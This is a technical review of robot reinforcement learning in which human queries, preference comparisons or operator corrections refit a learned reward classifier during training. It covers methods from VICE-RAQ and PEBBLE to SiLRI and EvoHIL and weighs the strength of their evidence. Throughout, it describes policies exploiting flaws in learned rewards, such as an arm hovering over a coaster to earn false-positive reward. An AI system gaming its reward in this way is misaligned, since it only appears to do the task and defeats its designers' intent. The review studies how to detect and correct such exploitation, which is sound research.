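The experiments on a real Sawyer arm used 80 success examples per task, compared with the 10,000 that Fu and colleagues used for their simulated pushing task. The robot had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The query counts apply only to VICE-RAQ and RAQ.

| Task | Queries | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Unrefitted classifier |
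|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 25 | about 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth | 50 | about 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelving a book | 75 | about 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Leaving the classifier unchanged failed on every task. For the cloth task, policy-generated negatives (VICE), human queries (RAQ), and the combination of the two all worked. The combination did better than either method alone on the other two tasks, with 100% success at both pushing and shelving. VICE alone succeeded 0% of the time at pushing and 60% at shelving, while RAQ alone succeeded 60% of the time at pushing and 0% at shelving.

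A "no" has no effect in VICE-RAQ, so any benefit of the queries in the pushing task must have come from confirmed successes, of which there were at most 25. The policy must have produced those successes before anyone could confirm them, so the queries may have helped turn occasional success into reliable success. Singh and colleagues do not report how many answers were "yes", which would have shown how few confirmations are enough.

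The book task also tested whether a classifier can accept more than one form of success. The example images showed the book in different slots, and the trained policy usually put it in the slot nearest to where the arm started. An ideal VICE classifier would favour whichever slot the policy used less often, but any such effect was too weak to stop the policy from usually using the nearest one.

### How much weight the robot results can bear

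Each percentage comes from 10 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 69% to 100% after ten successes, 26% to 88% after six, and 0% to 31% after none. The gaps between 0% and 100% are therefore far too large to come from luck in the test trials. A gap between 60% and 100% is less certain, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven.

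Those calculations cover only chance variation in the test trials. A second training run might produce a better or worse policy, and Singh and colleagues report no repeated runs on the robot. Their simulations suggest that this matters, because results for VICE and RAQ varied widely from seed to seed. VICE solved simulated pushing in all five runs but scored 0% on the real version. That gap may be due to differences between the simulator and the real scene, or to one unlucky training run.

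Two omissions also limit the conclusions. The experiments did not include VICE trained on 105 success photographs from the start, so they do not show whether the queries helped more than 25 more photographs would have. The paper also does not report how many failure images the unrefitted classifier received. According to the paper, how much a policy can exploit a classifier depends strongly on the classifier's negative examples, so a baseline with more of them might not have scored 0% throughout.

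The tuning seems reasonably fair. For each of their methods and each simulated task, the authors tried three amounts of classifier training, with and without mixup, and then made fresh runs for the reported results. The same amount of training worked well in every case except VICE-RAQ on the door task. This reduces the risk that they reported only lucky runs, but a search like that would be impractical for someone with a new robot task.

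All the robot results also come from one laboratory, one type of arm and simple tabletop scenes. They are good evidence that correcting a small classifier during training can work and that an uncorrected one can fail completely, but they provide little evidence about cluttered rooms or changing light.

### Later robot systems with human confirmation

No other laboratory appears to have repeated the comparison of VICE-RAQ, RAQ and VICE on a robot. The closest successor, *AVID*, came from the same university. Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019) trained a Sawyer arm to operate a coffee machine and to take a cup from a drawer. They filmed a person doing each task and used a network to translate the video into images of the robot. They used the frames showing the end of each stage as success examples for that stage's classifier, and all other robot images as negatives.

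AVID replaces the fixed query schedule with a threshold, querying a person only when the last image of an attempt scores high enough. If the person answers "yes", the image is added to the success examples and the robot moves on to the next stage. If the answer is "no", the robot explores to gather more images and the classifiers are retrained. A false positive therefore can't advance the robot, even before the classifier is retrained. The system needed fewer than 150 key presses. It also changed the source of the examples and the learning algorithm, so its success does not show how much the queries contributed.

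Researchers seem to have adopted VICE more widely than the human queries. Luo and colleagues offer VICE in the SERL toolkit but describe no queries to a person. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that starts with a pool of goal images and supplements the VICE reward with a bonus for unfamiliar states. *Self-Improving Robots* takes its success examples from the last frames of demonstrations.

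EvoHIL is the nearest recent comparison, although its operator chooses which successes to confirm. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested it under changed lighting, with and without the classifier updates. The success rate for pushing a sweet was 93% with the updates and 70% without them. For stowing a medicine box, it was 73% with them and 47% without. Each figure for the version without updates comes from 30 attempts by one selected policy from a single training run. The differences are a little over two standard errors, so luck in the test attempts alone probably doesn't explain them, but luck in training still could.

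Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also warn that training on people's confirmations, which still ranks images correctly if every kind of success is confirmed equally often, can rank them wrongly if some kinds are confirmed more often than others. This risk applies to VICE-RAQ because it chooses its queries by score, showing people the images its classifier already scores highest. A kind of success that the classifier scores low is therefore less likely to be confirmed and continues to count as a failure.

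### Uncertainty about unfamiliar images

Singh and colleagues suggested that a better measure of uncertainty might reduce the number of queries. Entropy is crude because a classifier can output 0.5 both for an image unlike anything it has seen and for one that is borderline. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020) points out that labelling the most uncertain image may hardly change the model, and instead proposes choosing the image whose label should most reduce uncertainty about similar images in future.

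Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, developed a classifier that handles unfamiliar states differently. To score a state, it asks how well the network could fit the existing data if that state were a success, and how well if it were a failure. If p₁ is the probability of success after training with the success label, and q₀ the probability of failure after training with the failure label, the score is

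p₁ / (p₁ + q₀)

The network can easily fit either label to a state unlike any in the data, so both numbers are high and the score is near 0.5. A state surrounded by many known failures is hard to fit with the success label, so its score is low. If the network treats every state separately, the formula becomes (G + 1) / (N + G + 2), where G is the number of times the state appears among the success examples and N is the number of times the policy has visited it. A state that appears in neither set scores 0.5, and a state that the policy has visited 98 times but that never appears among the success examples scores 0.01.

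Retraining the network twice for every score would be far too slow, so MURAL uses meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt with one training step per label. It learned faster than VICE on simulated versions of Singh and colleagues' pushing, lifting and door tasks, with five runs per method. However, the classifier received positions instead of images, and nobody answered queries during training. The result is evidence that MURAL gives a better reward between the start and the goal, but the experiments did not test whether the same uncertainty could be used to choose better questions.

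### Asking about situations the robot has not reached

A robot can only photograph the situations it gets into. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead used a learned model of the environment to generate imaginary behaviour for the user to label. Their method, ReQueST, searches for four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour with a high predicted reward, to expose false positives
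- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, to find unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled before

In a simple navigation task, the reward model was trained on examples of reaching a goal region from one side, and it wrongly assigned reward to the area beyond the goal as well. The high-reward queries targeted that area, and the simulated user's answers corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

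The researchers then removed one kind of query at a time. In navigation, performance fell only when they removed the disagreement queries. In a car-racing game played from images, it fell most when they removed the low-reward queries. This is evidence against the highest-scoring queries being the best choice in every task, although the three remaining kinds might have caught the same errors when the high-reward queries were removed. All the answers came from simulated users, with three runs per condition.

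In navigation, the advantage of ReQueST's queries about imaginary behaviour over queries about real rollouts also depended on the test conditions differing from the training conditions. The agent started in one corner of the map during training and in the opposite corner during the test, near a trap it had rarely or never visited. When the conditions matched, ReQueST did no better. A robot that practises and works at the same table is closer to the matched case. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later showed that ReQueST can work with real people in a simulated 3D world, but learning the environment model took 160 hours of human exploration.

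### The newest comparison of query rules

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, November 2026) compared several rules for deciding which stored states should receive reward labels. Its analysis starts from a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The limit is the sum of a term that depends only on the stored data and a term that depends on the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the states the best policy would visit. Labels can therefore lower the limit only by reducing uncertainty about those states.

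Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy would visit, so the SURE rule estimates which states lead, over several steps, to those to which the current model assigns the highest values. It multiplies this estimate by a measure of uncertainty, so a state has to rank reasonably high on both to be selected for a question. The table shows the share of states that needed a label before the policy reached 95% of the return it achieved with every reward known.

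| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Closeness to high-value states alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

Choosing queries by closeness to high-value states is the method most similar to Singh and colleagues' rule. It did better than uncertainty alone in the mazes but worse for the running robot. Combining the two worked best in every case, averaged over 50 trials, which makes this the strongest statistical evidence on how to choose a query.

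This result does not transfer directly to a robot that exploits errors in its visual reward model. The analysis assumes a cautious reward estimate that, with high probability, never exceeds the true reward. This largely rules out false positives, which are the reason for asking in RAQ. The stored data are also fixed, so no policy collects new examples that exploit errors in the reward. The experiments used no images or human answers, and even SURE's 0.20% in the medium maze amounts to roughly 4,000 labels, far more than the 25 to 75 in the Sawyer experiments.

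The timing of queries has received less attention than their content. Singh and colleagues spaced a limited number of queries evenly over the expected training time. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) tested a rule that asks for help only when learning stalls or gets worse. The rule reached 100% success on a simulated grasping task with 13.2% of the query budget, but asking at random times also reached 100%, with 12.6%. The task was very easy because the policy received the cube's position directly, and the answers were corrective actions instead of success labels. The result gives no reason yet to replace a fixed schedule.

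## Simulation evidence on updating the reward from preferences between clips

Success queries suit a task with a clear finished state, such as a mug on a coaster. They are less useful for walking, which has no such state, and a "no" does not show whether a failed attempt came close. A preference query, which compares two short clips, can rank one failure above another. Researchers have tested preference queries mostly in simulation, where a scripted teacher can answer thousands of them without human effort. The results are good evidence that asking during training works better than asking beforehand. They provide much less evidence about learning rewards from camera images, because most of the reward models took the simulator's positions and velocities as input instead.

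### Asking before training or during it

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games from comparisons between one- to two-second clips. During training, the software kept sending new clips of the policy's behaviour for comparison and refitting the reward model to the answers. With 700 answers, the policies for eight simulated robotics tasks nearly matched ones trained on the true reward.

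The researchers then repeated the training but asked all the questions at the start. The policies did poorly, because clips from early training taught the reward model only part of what mattered. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the rallies went on endlessly. The Atari reward model took the last four frames as input, so this is a case of a policy exploiting an image-based reward model that nobody was correcting. However, a scripted teacher gave the answers, the Atari results average about three runs, and a Pong screen is far simpler than a camera's view of a table.

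Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard rollouts soon after using them. These algorithms work well when the reward changes, but they need a lot of experience, which is a serious drawback on a real robot.

### How PEBBLE learns from comparisons

PEBBLE, the method of Lee and colleagues, reuses old rollouts from a replay buffer. Training begins with exploration, because an untrained policy moves at random and two clips of random twitching give a person little to choose between. For the first 10,000 steps, the policy earns reward for variety instead of for the task. The aim is to increase the state entropy, −E[log p(s)], which is highest when the policy visits all states equally often. Estimating p(s) directly is difficult, so the software rewards each state s by its distance from the kth nearest state in the buffer, s⁽ᵏ⁾:

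exploration reward = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

A state far from its neighbours is in a region the policy has rarely visited, so it receives more reward. The measure assumes that distance between states is meaningful, which is more plausible for joint angles than for raw pixels.

The teacher then compares pairs of clips. To learn from the answers, PEBBLE uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If R_A and R_B are the sums of the reward model's outputs over clips A and B, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

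P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Christiano and colleagues, who used the same model, compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, where y is 1 if the teacher prefers A, 0 if the teacher prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie:

loss = −y log P(A) − (1 − y) log(1 − P(A))

Suppose each clip lasts ten steps, the length that Lee and colleagues used for their robot-arm tasks. Clip A shows the arm hovering over the coaster, which the flawed reward model scores at 0.20 per step, for a total of 2.0. Clip B shows the arm pushing the mug part of the way, which scores 0.05 per step, for a total of 0.5. The model predicts that the teacher will prefer hovering with probability e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 0.82. If the teacher instead prefers pushing, the loss is −log 0.18 = 1.70, compared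 with 0.20 if the teacher had preferred hovering. Training lowers the total for hovering and raises the total for pushing. For example, if hovering falls to −1.0 and pushing rises to 2.0, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers pushing becomes 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05.

The main advantage of comparisons over success queries is that neither clip has to show a success. But the loss depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change it. The model therefore learns which behaviour is better without learning a threshold for success. The clips also have to show different behaviour, because if both show the arm hovering, the answer cannot teach the model that pushing is better.

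PEBBLE trains three copies of the reward model from different random starting points and can choose its questions in several ways. Uniform sampling picks pairs of clips at random, disagreement sampling picks pairs on which the three copies' predictions vary most, and entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. If the copies give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that clip A is preferred, an answer will help to settle which copy is right. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and disagreement sampling skips the pair while entropy sampling may pick it. Unlike Singh and colleagues' success queries, neither rule selects for high-scoring behaviour, so neither specifically targets false positives.

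After each batch of answers, PEBBLE refits the reward model and relabels the whole replay buffer, so every stored hovering step in the example changes from 0.20 to −0.10. Relabelling alone does not guarantee that the loop will settle.

### What the PEBBLE experiments found

Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times with a scripted teacher. Their locomotion tasks used a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, all simulated in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test problems. They tested PEBBLE with 400, 700 and 1,400 answers. With 1,400, it performed as well as its underlying learning algorithm did with the true reward. An updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method received 1,400 or 2,100 answers and performed worse than its own underlying algorithm did with the true reward.

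They also tested PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, another simulated benchmark. The arm had to open a door, a window and a drawer, close a drawer, press a button, and sweep an object to a target. PEBBLE again matched training on the true reward, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, and at that rate 50,000 answers would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

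Lee and colleagues tested the effect of each component by adding them one at a time on the four-legged robot, with 1,400 answers. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and adding initial exploration then sped up learning and improved the final result. The gain from relabelling is good evidence that outdated rewards harm performance, although it comes from one task.

How the queries were chosen mattered less consistently. Disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random choice on the four-legged robot but did no better than it on the walker or the cheetah. On the arm tasks, they made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on the rest. Christiano and colleagues had already found that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks.

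In both sets of experiments, the reward model learned more per question from comparisons of clips than from comparisons of single moments. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand a very short clip, so judging a slightly longer one took little extra time.

### What PEBBLE's reward model could see

The people in these experiments watched video, but the reward model was a small three-layer network that took the simulator's state and the action as input. Hu, Li and colleagues, who later ran PEBBLE on the same benchmarks, report that the state consists of 24 numbers for the walker, 17 for the cheetah, 58 for the four-legged robot and 39 for every Meta-world task. Because its inputs include the object's position, the reward model can't confuse a hidden coaster with a covered one, as a classifier reading camera images might. PEBBLE's experiments therefore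 test whether a reward model can learn from comparisons during training, but not whether comparisons correct the errors of a visual reward model.

Lee and colleagues report one experiment on reward exploitation. The benchmark's hand-written reward gave its maximum score to a walker that used only one leg. PEBBLE replaced this formula from the start with a reward learned from 200 answers from a person, and trained the walker to use both legs. This is evidence that preferences can express what a formula omits, but the experiment did not test refitting a learned reward that the policy has begun to exploit.

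The researchers themselves were the human trainers in that experiment and in the ones that taught new behaviours, such as a backflip, which took 50 answers. They knew the method and what feedback it needed. Their experiments show that the method can work with little human time, but other people might give less useful answers.

### Where the method stands now

PEBBLE is still a standard baseline, but newer methods often do better with fewer answers. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep its loop and split the reward into two parts:

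r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

The first part, r₀, stays fixed. It may be a formula that a language model wrote, a reward learned from demonstrations, or a hand-written guess such as the negative distance from the gripper to the object. The second part, r′, is a network that learns from preferences and corrects r₀ where r₀ conflicts with them.

In the simulations, PEBBLE normally received 50 answers every 5,000 steps. When the scripted teacher gave only five at a time, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with a hand-written or language-model guess at the reward stayed at 85% or above. The guess steers the early policy towards the object, so the first clips already show something worth comparing.

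Cao and colleagues also tested the more obvious approach of training a reward model on demonstrations and then continuing to train the same network on preferences. On a button-pressing task, success levelled off at 20% with this approach, but reached 100% when they kept the demonstration reward fixed and learned a separate correction. They attribute the difference to the abrupt change of training objective, which can damage what the network has already learned. The result comes from one simulated task, but it is a reason for caution when refitting a pretrained reward model with a different kind of label.

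The correction worked even when the guess was misleading. When the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written r₀, a policy trained on r₀ alone could not learn the task, but the full method still reached 100% success. The preference network receives r₀ as an input, so it can learn that high values of r₀ go with bad behaviour. Learning this required consistent answers, which a scripted teacher supplied.

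### How wrong answers affect the reward

Most tests of imperfect answers go back to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark from the same laboratory as PEBBLE. Researchers still use its simulated errors, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five kinds to every query. B-Pref's teachers start from the true reward, but each has a different fault:

- **Stochastic:** the teacher chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it sometimes prefers the worse clip, especially when the two are close.
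- **Mistaken:** the teacher reverses 10% of its answers at random.
- **Myopic:** the teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the first step of a 50-step clip has only 0.6% of the weight of the last.
- **Skipping:** the teacher declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
- **Equal:** the teacher declares a tie if the two clips have similar total rewards.

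PEBBLE performed well when teachers skipped questions or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, it did better with either kind of teacher than with one who always picked the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference. But it often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers, who give wrong answers. Letting people say "I can't tell" therefore seems safer than forcing them to choose.

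Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested a wider range of error rates. On a button-pressing task, PEBBLE succeeded 100% of the time with perfect answers and 93% with 10% of them reversed. With 30% reversed, it succeeded only 22% of the time, even with 20,000 answers instead of 10,000. Cao and colleagues report a much steeper fall on a task of the same name, where a related method, MRN, succeeded only 16% of the time with 10% of the answers reversed. An error rate that one system tolerates can evidently make another fail, so neither result gives a general limit.

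RIME tries to detect wrong answers by comparing them with the reward model's predictions. It discards an answer when −log P exceeds a threshold that changes during training, where P is the probability the model gave the preferred clip. If −log P exceeds 6.9, meaning P is below about 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses the answer instead. When 30% of the answers were wrong, RIME raised success from 22% to 80% on the button task and from 9% to 59% on a hammering task.

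The same filter could reverse correct answers when the policy is exploiting the reward model, because then the model is wrong and the person is right. If the two clips in the mug example lasted 50 steps instead of ten, their totals would be 10.0 for hovering and 2.5 for pushing. If a person preferred pushing, −log P would be 7.5, and RIME would reverse the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested random errors by the teacher, which do not create this situation, so their results do not show how often it would arise.

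Christiano and colleagues took a simpler precaution. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the reward model's predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. This limits the effect of a surprising answer on the loss while still counting it as evidence.

### What changes when people answer

Random reversals imitate human error only crudely, so direct comparisons between people and scripted teachers are valuable. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones over seven sets of recorded behaviour. The gap was larger on one walking task, where the score fell from 108 with scripted answers to 91 with human ones. The recordings were fixed in advance, so no policy was generating new behaviour to exploit the reward.

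In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robotics tasks, where the policy kept changing, human answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as scripted ones. On one task, though, human answers worked better than scripted ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Each human result came from a single training run, so these comparisons are rough.

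Non-experts may give much noisier answers. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and did much better than PEBBLE. The 40% may overstate the students' error rate, since some of them may have had a different idea of a good backflip.

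The newest human tests are still small. For *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers served as teachers, each answering 200 questions in under 30 minutes. Cao and colleagues recruited five volunteers, who gave 400 answers on a simulated window-opening task, and PEBBLE performed poorly with so few answers. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers were not judging from the video alone.

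### Choosing clips that people can tell apart

People often can't detect the tiny differences in total reward that a scripted teacher can. In *DAPPER* (2025), people compared pairs of behaviours of varying similarity and judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours differed enough. *CLARIFY* (2025) also found that people struggle to compare clips whose true rewards are close, and its method selects pairs that are easier to distinguish.

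Entropy sampling looks for pairs of clips whose predicted rewards are nearly equal, which is a problem because some of those pairs will also look nearly equal to a person. In the B-Pref experiments with the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues let one teacher declare a tie whenever the difference was small. With that teacher, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than other rules, yet the policies still earned higher returns. If the interface forces a choice, the same pairs could instead produce wrong answers, which PEBBLE handles badly.

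B-Pref also tested when to ask questions. With the same total number of questions, asking more of them early or late brought no large gain over spreading them evenly. This agrees with the little evidence available on success queries.

### Questions about behaviour the policy no longer shows

Questions can also be wasted because the replay buffer contains clips from every stage of training. An old clip may be informative about the reward in general but irrelevant to what the policy does now. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in a task where a point had to cross a square to reach a goal, and the reward was learned from only eight answers. Random and disagreement sampling usually chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing clips from the latest rollouts worked better.

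The QPA method draws its questions at random from recent rollouts, typically the last 10 to 60. The critic takes half of its training samples from those rollouts, and the reward model trains on many shorter pieces cut from each compared pair of clips. The table compares QPA's scores with PEBBLE's, each averaged over five runs. Locomotion scores are returns under the true reward, and arm scores are success rates.

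| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

The gain is large on the walker, but the differences on the arm tasks are small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 14 to 43 percentage points). QPA changes several things at once, but Hu and colleagues also tested the choice of clips alone on three walking and running tasks and still found a clear improvement over PEBBLE. The evidence for asking about recent behaviour is therefore good for locomotion and weak for manipulation.

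They support the idea with a bound on the critic's error. If the reward model is wrong by ε on average over the situations the current policy visits, and the critic adds an error of α, the estimated future reward is wrong by at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

on average over those situations. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the estimate of future reward. Accuracy where the policy currently operates is thus worth paying for. But the bound does not cover situations the policy hasn't reached, and a false positive there could attract it later.

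Recent clips may also be too similar to compare. If the policy has settled into hovering over the coaster, its latest rollouts all show hovering, and a person can't say which is better. A clip from early exploration in which the arm happened to nudge the mug would be more useful. Hu and colleagues did find that taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole buffer made locomotion worse. But their scripted teacher could rank nearly identical clips by small differences in reward, so this result may not apply to a person watching a robot that has stopped making progress.

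Singh and colleagues' success queries partly avoid the problem of old behaviour, because they draw only on images recorded since the last query. They also don't need a contrasting clip, since a person can reject an image of hovering without one.

### Learning from images and testing on a real robot

B-Pref deliberately left out images because learning to interpret them would have added a second difficulty to the one under study. Recent work has started to include them. In *SPEAR* (2026), both the policy and the reward model receive images, though a vision-language model answers the preference queries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports promising results on image tasks, but its reward model uses features from a pretrained image network instead of raw pixels. Such a network may ignore irrelevant details that a network trained from scratch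 on a few hundred comparisons would learn.

In two simulated arm tasks with image input, all three versions of Cao and colleagues' method outperformed PEBBLE, and the version with a reward learned from 100 demonstrations did nearly as well as training on the true reward. That version also gave the policy its trained image encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from images. They think this probably helped, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a better reward.

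*SENIOR* (2025) combines query selection with exploration guided by preferences, and reports faster learning from fewer answers than competing methods on real manipulation tasks. Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation with scripted answers, then ran them without further training on a physical Franka arm, a common research robot. After 800,000 simulated steps, PEBBLE succeeded in 90% of attempts at pushing a block and their method in 95%. When the task was to pick up the block and move it to a target, PEBBLE never succeeded, while their method reached 95%.

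These figures show that a policy trained on preferences can work outside the simulator, and that PEBBLE can fail completely on a harder task. But the policies received the block's position from a marker attached to it, not from learned visual features. Nobody compared clips of the real arm, and the reward model was not used after training in the simulator.

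## Reports from real-robot training systems that correct the reward during training

People who train real robots usually stand beside them, so they can correct the reward model's mistakes as they happen. Reports on systems trained this way suggest that a classifier trained beforehand can be good enough while the scene stays the same and the robot works in a small space. Refitting seems to help most when these conditions change. It is harder to tell how much of a robot's success comes from refitting, because most of these systems also differ from their predecessors in several other ways.

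### A classifier trained before the policy

HIL-SERL, the 2024 system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, is the usual point of comparison, and it does not refit its reward classifier. Before policy training, an operator collects the classifier's training images by steering the robot through the task with a 3D mouse and clicking a button whenever the task is complete. Images marked by a click count as successes, and all others count as failures. The classifier is a small image network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, with two new layers on top.

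For some tasks, the operators also recorded failures that the classifier might accept and successes that it might reject. These images resemble the corrections made during training, but the operators collected them by steering the arm by hand, before any policy had trained against the classifier. The finished classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task.

Eleven policies learned from these classifiers to do jobs such as inserting a memory module and fitting a belt over two pulleys, and all reached a 100% success rate. The belt policy took six hours to train, and the others took between 1 and 2.5 hours. In a twelfth task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person rather than a classifier judged every attempt.

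A policy therefore does not always exploit a frozen classifier, even though Singh and colleagues saw 0% success on all three of their tasks without refitting. Several features of HIL-SERL may explain the difference. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and human corrections, which show real progress. The operator takes over when the policy gets stuck, and the starting position varies by at most 8 cm. Any of these could keep the policy away from images that the classifier misclassifies, but none of them corrects the classifier's errors.

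The same approach is still in use in *PAKT*, which gives a reward whenever the output of its frozen classifier exceeds 0.85. When an operator takes over during training, *PAKT* adds the recorded actions to the policy's training data but doesn't update the classifier.

### Correcting the classifier with a foot pedal

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* describes SiLRI, a system in which objects could move up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the robot could turn its hand freely. The researchers point out that a classifier with 95% precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot starts to learn.

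Precision is the share of accepted images that really show success, so it depends on how common success is. A classifier that recognises every success and wrongly accepts 1% of failures would have a precision of 95% on a test set of 200 successes and 1,000 failures, because it would accept all 200 successes and 10 failures. But an untrained policy might produce only one success in 1,000 images. The same classifier would then accept that success and about ten failures, for a precision of about 9%, even before training has drawn the policy towards those failures.

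SiLRI's reward makes false positives especially attractive to the policy. A success gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, every other step gives −0.05, and the discount factor γ is 0.97. An immediate false positive is therefore worth 10, while a real success 30 steps later is worth about 3.

The foot pedal comes from *HACTS* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system by the same group, which used it only to switch between the policy and human control. *HACTS* trained its classifier once, on about 200 successes and 1,000 failures. In SiLRI, the operator also uses the pedal to correct rewards. In the mug task, for example, the operator marks a false positive if the classifier ends an attempt while the mug is still beside the coaster, and a missed success if the attempt continues after the mug is in place. The system adds each corrected label to a store of reward examples and then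 retrains the classifier.

This arrangement avoids two weaknesses of the methods described earlier. A "no" adds new information, whereas in VICE-RAQ the image was already labeled negative. It also doesn't label the policy's successes as failures by default. However, somebody has to watch every attempt closely, because a mistake the operator overlooks produces no corrected label.

A correction also helps only if the classifier's cameras show what the operator saw. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) gives the example of a plug not fully inserted into a socket. The operator can tell, but the base camera may not show it.

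No experiment shows how much the pedal corrections help SiLRI. The researchers tested three changes to how the policy learns, all on a bin-closing task, but did not vary the classifier. Comparisons with other systems don't show the corrections' effect either. The researchers call the corrected classifier critical for all the reinforcement learning methods they tested, including HIL-SERL, so the competing methods apparently used it too.

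The closest comparison is between the two systems from this group. Xu and colleagues' system, which used a frozen classifier, reached 80% success at closing a bin after 45 minutes of training on the robot. SiLRI reached 100% after 40 minutes. But those figures come from 10 and 15 attempts, on different robot arms and with different learning algorithms, so they provide almost no evidence about the classifier.

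### How EvoHIL labels its images

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues require less of the operator, who only has to confirm successes. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the operator confirms a success or when two consecutive classifier outputs exceed 0.95, but only confirmed images become positive training examples.

An image can therefore earn the robot a reward and still enter the classifier's training set as a failure. This is meant to stop the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes. Suppose it scores an image of the arm hovering over the coaster at 0.97. If that score counted as a label, the image would be added to the successes, and the next classifier would be even more likely to classify hovering as a success. Under EvoHIL's rule, the image is added to the failures unless the operator wrongly confirms it.

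The rule has the same effect when the classifier is right. If the classifier recognises a real success before the operator does, the attempt ends, and the image counts as a failure unless the operator confirms the success. The operator therefore has to keep confirming successes even when the classifier seems reliable, or the classifier will gradually become less reliable.

How many missed confirmations the classifier can tolerate follows from the earlier formula for an ideal classifier. EvoHIL trains on five negatives for every positive. If a share u of the negatives are really successes, an ideal classifier scores success at

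1 / (1 + 5u)

if the extra terms in EvoHIL's training loss are left out. The score stays above the threshold of 0.95 only while u is below about 1%. In the final tests, an attempt at pushing a sweet lasted about 80 images on average. One unconfirmed success image in every such attempt would make u about 1.3% and lower the score to 0.94, just under the threshold. Old failures in the store leave more room for missed confirmations, and so do longer tasks.

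A separate problem is that the operator may confirm some kinds of success more often than others. EvoHIL's analysis treats the chance that an image is confirmed as the chance that it shows success, multiplied by the chance that the operator confirms that kind of success. For example, if the operator confirms one kind of success only half the time, a clear image of it gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. An unclear image with a 60% chance of showing a kind of success the operator always confirms gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and ranks higher.

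### How EvoHIL updates the classifier

Each update starts with the confirmed images, which the system randomly crops and recolours to make the classifier less sensitive to such changes. An extra loss term penalises outputs that differ from the original classifier's. This makes it harder for a few new labels to override what the classifier had learned, but it also slows the correction when the original classifier is badly wrong.

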